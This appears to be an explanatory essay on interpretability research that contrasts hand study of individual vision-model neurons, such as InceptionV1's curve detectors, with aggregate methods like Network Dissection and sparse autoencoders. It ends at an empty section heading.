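# Inspecting neural network features one by one versus measuring them in aggregate

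## Looking at single neurons and measuring whole networks

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It contains thousands, sometimes millions, of small computing elements called neurons. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside such a program. They can study a few neurons closely, looking at what activates each one and which other neurons feed it, or they can compute a number over all the neurons, such as the share that respond to some recognisable object.

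Studying neurons one by one is slow. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) asked what picture would emerge if people spent "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections". Most of its examples came from a vision model with about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to attempt this. The paper also conceded that a claim about a handful of neurons covers much less than a claim about the whole model. A number computed over every neuron covers the whole network and lets researchers compare one network with another, but it is useful only if it tracks what they care about. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn) warns that a single summary number always hides most of what is going on in the data, but also admits that researchers fool themselves very easily with qualitative work.

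### Inside a vision model

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and uses the sum to produce one number, its *activation*. Under the common *rectified linear* rule (ReLU), the activation is the sum itself, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1, the weights 2 and −1, and the bias −4. The sum is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so the activation is 1. If the second input rose to 5, the sum would be −3 and the activation would be 0. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. An input with a positive weight pushes the neuron towards firing, and one with a negative weight pushes it away. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

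Training sets the network's weights. The training program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a great many times. Nobody decides what any particular neuron should respond to, so researchers have to find that out after training.

InceptionV1, the vision model in *Zoom In*, is an image classifier. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, an entry in that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network passes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels through 22 layers, which have nearly seven million weights in total, and gives each class a probability.

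The model is *convolutional*. Each neuron applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image, so a neuron that responds to a curve will respond to it anywhere in the image. The result is a map of activations, called a channel. Olah and colleagues count the whole channel as one neuron, while *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about making images that activate neurons, uses the word for a channel at one position.

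Layer 3b outputs 480 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, which makes 376,320 activations for each image but only 480 neurons, because each channel counts as one neuron. Szegedy and colleagues built the layer from four parallel branches: 128 channels come from 1×1 filters, 192 from 3×3 filters, 96 from 5×5 filters, and 64 from a branch that first takes the largest value in each neighbourhood. The next layer receives all 480 channels stacked together. Researchers refer to a neuron by layer and number, so 3b:379 is number 379 in layer 3b. Early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later ones contain detectors for things like wheels and floppy ears.

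### Language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model puts a high probability on "Mary".

Most current language models are *transformers*. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to that list using two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another, for instance from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. *Multi-layer perceptrons* process each position separately and contain neurons much like those in a vision model. Researchers who study language models therefore inspect heads as well as neurons.

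### Features, directions and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a mention of a famous person. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. Barez and colleagues require that the feature's activation predict the presence of the property, and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour to match.

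Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. Other features are represented by a *direction*, a weighted combination of the activations of neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the rest.

A *circuit* is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out part of the network's computation. Olah and colleagues describe one that ends in layer 4c of InceptionV1, where a neuron detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of its receptive field with wheels in the lower part. To their surprise, the next layer has no pure car neuron, and the weights instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

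A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images made to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which have no subtle property in common. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them represents 25 pairs of meanings.

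### Three features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how it can work.

Suppose the features are cat faces, car fronts and clocks, and a picture seldom contains more than one of them. A cat face sets the two neurons to (0.5, 0.87), a car front to (0.5, −0.87) and a clock to (−1, 0). The neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. Drawn as arrows from the origin, the three pairs point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero.

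| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face and car front | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any feature that is present alone is recovered intact. Two features present together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Neuron 1 has the same activation for a cat face as for a car front, so someone who looked only at that neuron could not tell the two apart.

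How much damage this does depends on how often features occur together, and the ideal case is features that never can. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures containing any of them contain more than one. If each appeared in half of all pictures, the figure would be 57%. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the general rule that the chance of one feature being present without the other grows in proportion to their frequency, while the chance of both being present grows with its square.

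Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of storage problem. A network with two hidden neurons and five features of unequal importance, all always present, kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. Networks stored more features when the features were rare. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, were arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had neurons. Real layers have hundreds of neurons or more, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so real layers have room for far more extra features than these small networks.

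It is less certain that superposition occurs in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it there as a hypothesis, and they point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, whereas frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own. Where superposition does occur, reading neurons one by one can miss a feature that no single neuron carries, and so can averaging a score over all the neurons.

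### The usual tools

*Dataset examples* are real inputs chosen by how strongly they activate a neuron or feature. *Feature visualization* produces an artificial image by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to raise the activation. This image helps separate what causes the activation from what tends to accompany it, but it usually shows one extreme case, while dataset examples can cover the whole range. In *Feature Visualization*, a first image for neuron 4a:143 suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. More varied images and dataset examples pointed to fur texture, and one of the dataset examples was a spoon. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero, to see what changes. It tests whether the model relies on a neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that this is different from testing whether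 a written description of the neuron is right. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some dictionaries hold millions of features, more than any group of people could look through.

### Scope, evidence and examiner

Arguments over close study and measurement often treat three questions as one: whether a study covers one unit or many, whether its evidence is a picture, a description or a number, and whether a person or a program does the examining. In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues describe the early work as largely manual, with researchers examining individual neurons and reporting qualitative findings before more systematic approaches arrived. It is roughly fair to say that studies from that period combined a single unit, a verbal description and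 a human examiner, but the three do not go together in general.

A study of a single neuron can be quantitative. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand to check what neuron 3b:379 responds to, and the paper reports many measurements, including that the neuron fires in just 11% of cases. Pictures can also cover a whole network, as in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has images for all the channels of GoogLeNet.

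A program can also go through components one at a time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave the language model Claude Opus 4.1 standard interpretability tools to investigate individual attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and ordered new experiments. For each component, it averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds and produced a short written description, much as a human researcher might.

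Human inspection can also produce a score. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowd workers judge explanations of individual vision neurons, then pooled their judgements to compare five methods of producing such explanations. Choosing carefully which images to show the workers cut the labelling cost about 30-fold. Together with the paper's other methods, this reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. Most people think of measurement as a program that computes a number over every neuron, as in Network Dissection, a method for labelling neurons automatically.

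In *manual inspection*, a person closely studies single neurons, features or circuits, and may take measurements as part of this. An *aggregate measure* is a number that summarises many units, many inputs or both. The 11% for 3b:379 is an aggregate measure because it summarises one neuron over a large set of images.

Testing a single unit on many inputs can cast doubt on its label without a survey of other units. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the piece of text just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 more examples. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

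## Curve detectors in InceptionV1, examined by hand

In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain individual neurons in InceptionV1 from their weights. By 2020 this had become a project of OpenAI's Clarity team, which set out to go through the whole model neuron by neuron. The team published the results as the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill. One circuit or one small family of neurons is an unusually narrow topic for a machine-learning paper, so the series consisted of short articles with invited comments from experts in neighbouring fields.

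*Zoom In* opened the series with three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The team called this *universality*.

Olah and colleagues described the claims as speculative. They borrowed the format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

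Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Some thought that image classifiers respond to little more than texture, and others suspected that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Curve detectors made a good test case because they fell between edge detectors, which almost everyone agreed exist in early layers, and ear or face detectors, which far fewer people believed in. A computer can also draw any number of curves to test the neurons with, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can trace their inputs all the way back.

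Layer 3b has ten curve detectors. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation.

### Seven lines of evidence

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Several come from neuroscience, and none is specific to curves, so researchers can apply the same arguments to other neurons.

| Evidence | Result | Explanation it counts against |
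|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves | Curves merely accompany whatever activates the neuron |
| Dataset examples | Photographs with the strongest activations reliably contain curves at the expected orientation | The neuron responds to curves in artificial images but to something else in photographs |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neuron near one orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners never do so strongly | The neuron responds to objects that tend to have curves, or to any line at the right angle |
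| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts | The neurons detect different things that look alike |
| Implementation | The weights from earlier neurons form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves | There is a second cause of firing that the test images did not contain |
| Use | Later neurons with strong input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces | The response to curves is a by-product with no role in the network |
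| Handwritten circuit | Weights that a person sets by hand produce similar behaviour | The description of the procedure leaves out something essential |

Each argument partly makes up for the limits of the others. Feature visualization shows that curves cause the neurons to fire, and dataset examples cover the weaker activations. The argument from implementation could in principle reveal a cause of firing that nobody had thought to test, but the curve detectors have many small weights whose role the team did not understand. Olah and colleagues therefore left open the possibility that the neurons also respond to a second kind of stimulus, provided that it is rare or activates them only weakly.

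### Neuron 3b:379

Studying weak activations required looking at many images, so Nick Cammarata and his co-authors concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379. Its value before the ReLU step averages about −200, far below the zero it must exceed to fire. It fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and larger activations are exponentially rarer.

The team took random pieces of ImageNet photographs and sorted them by the neuron's activation. The pieces with the highest activations contained curves much like the one in the feature visualization. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, which were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. When the neuron's weighted input sum was near zero, the pieces mostly contained straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative sums came mostly from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's best orientation.

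An arrangement like this can mislead, because the activation is one number for the whole piece of photograph and doesn't show which part produced it. Many of the strongest activations came from clocks, so someone might have mistaken 3b:379 for a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied every activation in layer 3a by its weight to 3b:379, which gives each earlier neuron's contribution to the sum. They then used feature visualization to turn these contributions into an image, which showed curves.

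Cammarata sorted his 800-odd images without knowing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so the rare strong responses got as much attention as the common weak ones. He used four groups:

- **Curve:** a curve at about the right orientation crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** the curve has a significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
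- **Unrelated:** there is no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** the curve is more than 45 degrees from the neuron's best orientation.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, but the neuron also activated on many images in which Cammarata had not seen a suitable curve. After hundreds of images he had begun to see afterimages, and he could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. When the team visualized the contributions from layer 3a for these images, many turned out to contain subtle curves, and the team concluded that the neuron was better than a person at finding them. That may be right, but the check depends on the same network, because it shows whatever the earlier curve and line detectors responded to, which could be noise. Having a second person label the same images would have been more convincing.

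### Counting firings or weighing them

Tests of a detector usually report its *precision*, the share of its firings that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of real cases in which it fires. The team left out the standard graph of one against the other. 3b:379 is silent or barely active on nearly all images. Only a small fraction of these images contain curves, but this group is so large that it still includes most of the images that would be labeled "curve". Some of those labels are wrong, and even a low error rate matters a great deal in a group this size.

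Suppose a neuron fires for all 1,000 real curves in a collection and for none of the 890,000 other images. Its true recall is 100%. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of the other images as curves, that adds 8,900 false curves, and the measured recall drops to 1,000 out of 9,900, or about 10%. The team had a good reason to leave the graph out, but the omission also means that nobody knows how many real curves 3b:379 misses.

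Precision was also hard to measure, because strong activations are too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation occurs, and nearly all firings are weak activations, where the neuron is least selective. The team instead weighted each activation by its *contribution to expected value*, x · p(x), where x is the activation and p(x) is the probability that it occurs. These contributions sum to the neuron's average activation.

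A made-up neuron with only two activations above zero shows how much difference this makes. Like 3b:379, it fires in 11% of cases.

| Activation x | Probability p(x) | Share of firings | x · p(x) | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 0.10 | 17% |
| 50 | 1% | 9% | 0.50 | 83% |

If every strong activation came from a curve and every weak one from something else, curves would account for 9% of the neuron's firings and 83% of its average activation. The neuron would look like a poor curve detector by the first measure and a good one by the second, even though both numbers are correct.

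For 3b:379, the team combined these weights with the proportions of Cammarata's four groups at each level of activation. Curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the expected value. Without the weighting, the cases where the neuron responds most selectively had barely shown up.

People who already believe that the neuron detects curves have a motive to prefer the second summary, so its weighting needs an independent justification. A reasonable one is that the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 50 changes the next sum fifty times as much as an activation of 1. Large activations may matter even more because some parts of the network pass on only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, but the 55% figure would be the same if some of that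 45% came from a genuine second stimulus.

### Drawing curves to order

The team drew its own curves because ImageNet photographs are not labelled with the radius and angle of every curve in them. It varied the orientation and curvature of the drawings and mapped the activation for each combination. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

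The neuron fires in a roughly triangular region of the map. Nearly straight curves activate it only within a narrow range of orientations, while tight curves activate it across a wide one. This is expected, because a tight curve turns through more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. The map also has thin wisps, where a barely visible change in a drawing moves the activation by several standard deviations. So the detector is fragile, and someone could probably fool it with small changes to the pixels.

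The neuron also responds weakly to straight edges aligned with its preferred curve, so almost any shape in that orientation might activate it. To test this, the team drew corners, each made of two straight lines. The activations formed two narrow bands, one for each line when it aligned with the preferred curve, and were strongest where the bands met. The team then rounded the corners in stages. Each rounder version activated the neuron more strongly than the last, and the space between the two bands gradually filled in.

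To compare the whole family, Cammarata devised the *radial tuning curve*, a circular plot that shows orientation as the angle and activation as the distance from the centre. Each neuron appears as a petal. The ten petals in 3b cover most of the circle but leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. *Zoom In* had described the family as covering all 360 degrees. The team's partial explanation was that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill the gaps.

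InceptionV1 also has curve neurons in the layers before and after 3b. Those in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but this weak response is gone by 3b. In 4a, the next layer, it is harder to say what counts as a curve detector. Neuron 4a:406 seems to respond to upward-facing curves and to two other angles. In dataset examples, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the team preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles, though they admitted that this was a judgement call.

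### How the weights detect a curve

The curve neurons in 3b receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects an earlier detector to a later one. If both detectors respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. A small curve that runs along the larger one, which Olah and colleagues call a tangent curve, therefore raises the later detector's activation. If the earlier detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the same curve are negative.

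Suppose a neuron responds to rainbow-shaped arcs and its grid covers five points along the arc. At each point, a small arc of the same kind adds 1 to the sum, and one facing the other way subtracts 1. The bias is −2.

- A full rainbow gives 5 − 2 = 3, and the neuron fires.
- A fragment that covers only two of the points gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the neuron stays silent.
- An S-shaped line that matches at three points and opposes at the other two gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the neuron stays silent again.

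Without the negative weights, the S-shape would give 3 − 2 = 1 and activate the neuron.

The real weights are more detailed than this. When an earlier detector's orientation differs slightly from the later one's, its positive weights are larger at the end of the curve it matches better. The whole pattern of weights also rotates from one curve neuron to the next. The published grids are simplified. The connection passes through an intermediate set of 1×1 filters with its own ReLU, but the team multiplied the two sets of weights together as though that ReLU were absent.

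If this account is right, someone who follows it should be able to build a curve detector without training a network. Olah's slides for a mid-2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these handmade neurons with the ones InceptionV1 learned, using drawn curves, and found that their activations were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations.

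This is probably the strongest of the seven arguments, because a vague or mistaken description would not have produced a working detector. It shows that the procedure is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence about the small, unexplained weights in InceptionV1, since drawings of curves might never trigger whatever those weights do.

### Stranger neurons

People can understand features they did not expect to find, as the team did with *high-low frequency detectors*. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that respond to fine, busy texture on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other. Typical dataset examples were objects in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. The neurons also fired for a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny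 screen, so they do not need a blurred background.

The weights also helped explain the high-low frequency detectors. These detectors all draw on the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, but in different spatial arrangements. In layer 3b, eight of the 20 neurons with the largest weights from these detectors help find boundaries, which suggests that the network uses a change in texture as evidence of a boundary between objects.

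Schubert and Voss's group found similar neurons in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Olah and colleagues had already found curve detectors in several architectures, and in models trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence for universality anecdotal because they had not yet compared models systematically. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) added more evidence by using radial tuning curves to study curve-detecting features in vision transformers, newer models that process an image as a grid of patches.

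A circuit for dog heads shows that the method can also work deeper in the network. Over three layers, one pathway handles heads facing left and a mirrored pathway handles heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and both then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A simpler network could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced something so orderly. They also tested their account by removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks. Olah reported that the model then misclassified animals that faced right.

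Neuron 4e:55 posed a different problem because it responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. People found all three meanings by inspection, and the team could study each one separately. But the team could not untangle the connections between such polysemantic neurons, and hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" them into pure features or to train networks without them. Olah asked in his slides whether anyone could detect polysemantic neurons without a person looking at them, and whether there might be features that nobody sees because each is only a small part of many neurons.

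### The cost of looking closely

The team expected to spend a week on the ten neurons in the curve family, but the work took months. At two months for every ten neurons, one team would need more than 160 years to examine all 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1.

This overstates the problem, because the team developed many of its techniques along the way and could reuse them on other neurons. The researchers also said they had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance, from the feature visualizations and dataset examples, and that the months of further work mostly added detail. If first impressions are usually right, that is encouraging for anyone who wants to cover a whole network. The curve study supports trusting them for one family, which the team had chosen partly because it was easy to test. Later experiments directly measured whether feature visualizations and dataset examples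 give people in general a correct idea of a neuron.

By mid-2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons "quite well", including around 80% of those in early vision. The team's catalogue of early vision, the first five layers, has 1,056 neurons, so about 845 of the understood neurons were there. The other 2,150 or so were just under a quarter of the roughly 9,000 neurons in later layers, which deal with animals, cars and other whole objects.

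These figures are also less reliable than they look. There was no fixed test for understanding a neuron quite well, and while some neurons in the catalogue got a whole article, many got a few minutes. The team described some families as categories of convenience. *Zoom In* defended this kind of work by comparing interpretability with natural science, where careful observation often comes before measurement.

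### Filling the gaps with sparse autoencoders

Four years later, researchers could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the hidden features that Olah had asked about in his slides. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the same five early layers. For 3b, the SAE covered only the branch with 5×5 filters, where most of the curve neurons are. That branch has 96 neurons, and the SAE's dictionary had 768 features, eight times as many.

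Gorton then repeated the original tests, using drawn curves at many orientations and radii and the same circular plots. Some of the SAE features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations the known neurons did not cover. These curve detectors were already in the network, but they were spread over several neurons, so the hand study could not have found them by examining 3b:379 and the other nine curve neurons one at a time.

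The SAE split the double curve neurons in a similar way. It split neuron 3b:359 mainly into three features, two of which responded to a single curve each. The third was another double curve detector, which Gorton suspected the SAE had failed to split. Two more SAEs, trained with a stronger penalty on using many features at once, supported this. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features grew. This neuron, which the team had seen as helping to fill the gaps, was probably a mixture of separate curve detectors.

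Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered its results as examples, without a systematic count. Training the SAE on one branch relied on the assumption that each feature stays within that branch, but an appendix to a later version reports that many do not. In an SAE trained on the whole of 3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on neurons in the 5×5 branch. The first SAE had therefore missed some features, much as the neuron-by-neuron study had missed curve detectors, because it covered too small a part of the layer at once.

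One line of follow-up work automated the sorting of neurons into families, which the Clarity team had done by eye. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a variant of the SAE on the combined activations from each image and its rotated and mirrored copies, 32 versions in all. The features formed clusters that largely matched the team's families. The method also distinguished curves from lines without help, because a line looks the same after half a turn and a curve does not.

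*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied SAEs deeper in the network, to layers 4a to 4e, where neurons had been hardest to read. It found separate features in 4b for animals facing left and animals facing right, and both fed a feature in 4c for animal faces. This looks a lot like the dog-head circuit from 2020, although Bozoukov's evidence also consists of selected examples.

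### One curve feature or many

The SAE's new curve detectors fill gaps left by the ten neurons. Would a larger SAE find still more curve detectors, and would those be real?

As a curve's orientation turns through 360 degrees, the layer's activations change smoothly and return to where they started, tracing a closed loop. Mathematicians call a smooth shape like this a *manifold*. In the simplest case the loop is a circle, and a curve at angle θ sits at the point (cos θ, sin θ). A detector that points towards angle φ computes cos(θ − φ). With a bias of −0.9, it fires only when θ is within about 26 degrees of φ, and seven such detectors are enough to cover the circle. With a bias of −0.99, it fires only within about 8 degrees, and covering the circle takes 23. The number of detectors needed to cover the same circle depends only on how narrow each one is.

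Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from this kind of circle. Larger dictionaries cut it into more and narrower slices, and the training loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of slices. An SAE could therefore use much of its dictionary on one common continuous feature and fail to learn rarer ones. It is unclear whether this happens in real networks. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they might in a real model, the SAEs did not slice up the shape and the loss soon levelled off.

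*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Cammarata, re-examined the curve features of InceptionV1. Its method gives each feature a block of several directions that switch on and off together, rather than a single direction. One block responded to curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. On this view, the curve neurons and Gorton's SAE features each capture part of a single feature, and the large number of SAE curve detectors is a product of the SAE rather than the network.

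The loop was more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues broke the 16-dimensional block's response down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve makes a full turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total. The second wave is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by half a turn. This may explain the Clarity team's 2020 observation that some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn.

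A method designed to find blocks will tend to produce them, so this result is not neutral evidence that the network has one curve feature. The regular pattern of waves does support that claim, because Fel and colleagues found it to be far from what a random baseline would give. 3b:379 still fires for the curves that Cammarata sorted by hand, but the result bears on the first claim of *Zoom In*, that a feature corresponds to a direction. If Fel and colleagues are right, the orientation of a curve takes several directions at once, and a researcher who studies any one of them, whether it is a neuron or an SAE feature, is studying only part of the feature.

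## Network Dissection: counting the neurons that match a concept

Three years before *Zoom In*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT published a way to label every neuron in a layer without anyone having to inspect each one. *Network Dissection* (2017) treated each neuron as a crude program for outlining things in photographs, and scored it by how well its outlines matched ones that people had drawn. It then measured how interpretable a layer was by counting the concepts for which the layer had a matching neuron.

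### From activations to a count

The method needs photographs in which people have marked what each part shows. The group merged five existing collections into Broden, which has more than 60,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

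For each neuron, the program does the following:

1. It runs every image through the network and records the neuron's activation at each position.
2. It finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. It enlarges each map of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. These are the neuron's active region.
4. For each concept, it counts the pixels that lie in both the active region and the labelled region, and divides by the number that lie in at least one of them. Both counts run over the whole dataset. The result is the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match.
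5. It gives the neuron the label with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector.

The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

Suppose the active region has 400 pixels, the labelled region has 600, and they share 100. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 100 = 900 pixels, so the IoU is 100/900, or 0.11. This is almost three times the cut-off, even though three quarters of the active region lies outside the labelled region. For regions of these sizes, 39 shared pixels would be enough to pass the cut-off.

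The cut-off has to be low partly because the active region has a fixed size. It covers 0.5% of the pixels, while a concept may cover far more or far less, and the IoU can never exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a neuron that never strays outside it scores at most 0.05. If a concept covers 0.01%, the maximum is 0.02, and no neuron can count as its detector. (These limits are approximate, because the program only compares the regions in images that have labels of the relevant kind.)

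Bau and colleagues checked the labels with crowd workers, who saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an older vision model with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise scenes. The check covered only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of those written by people. The program therefore works best on objects and worst on the simple patterns that early layers detect.

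### Comparing networks

The group gave every layer one score, so it could compare networks that nobody had time to study by hand. Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers of AlexNet, and object and part detectors became more common in the later ones. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as an input.

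Changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks, so the comparisons between networks are more reliable than the individual labels. The order does depend on how detectors are counted. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) ranked ResNet first by number of distinct detectors, ahead of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided that number by the number of neurons in the layer, VGG came first. They acknowledged that the plain count might favour large networks.

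### Rotating the axes

The most important result concerned whether single neurons are easier to interpret than combinations of neurons. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others had reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random combinations of neurons in later layers were just as interpretable as single neurons. If so, a neuron would be no more meaningful than any other direction in the layer's activation space.

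A layer of 256 neurons outputs 256 numbers at each position, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. Rotating the axes gives the same point 256 new coordinates, each a weighted combination of the old ones. With only two neurons, A for trees and B for cars, a rotation of 45 degrees gives the coordinates 0.71A + 0.71B and 0.71B − 0.71A. The first is high for trees and for cars. The rotation loses no information, because subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 0.71 gives A again. The next layer's weights can undo the rotation in this way, so the rotated network produces exactly the same outputs as the original.

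Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and counted the distinct detectors again. The number fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on scenes and another trained on objects, and the count fell in both. When they retrained the later layers of a scene network from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% without.

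Looking at one model's neurons could not have shown this, because even if every neuron had a clear meaning, random directions through the same layer might look equally clear. Finding out requires measuring the rate of clear meanings in the same way for neurons and for random directions. The network's behaviour can't answer the question either, since it is the same in both cases.

Looking at the rotated directions could have given the wrong answer. The images that most activated one of them consistently showed heads, so it looked like a good head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads.

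Network Dissection found that neurons match labelled concepts better than *random* directions do. This leaves open whether some other set of directions would match them better than neurons do. Gorton's SAE features suggest that some directions do, at least for curves.

The experiment also suggested why *batch normalisation*, a technique that rescales the activations in each layer to speed up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while leaving its accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suspected that the technique makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

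### Neurons that the labels do not fit

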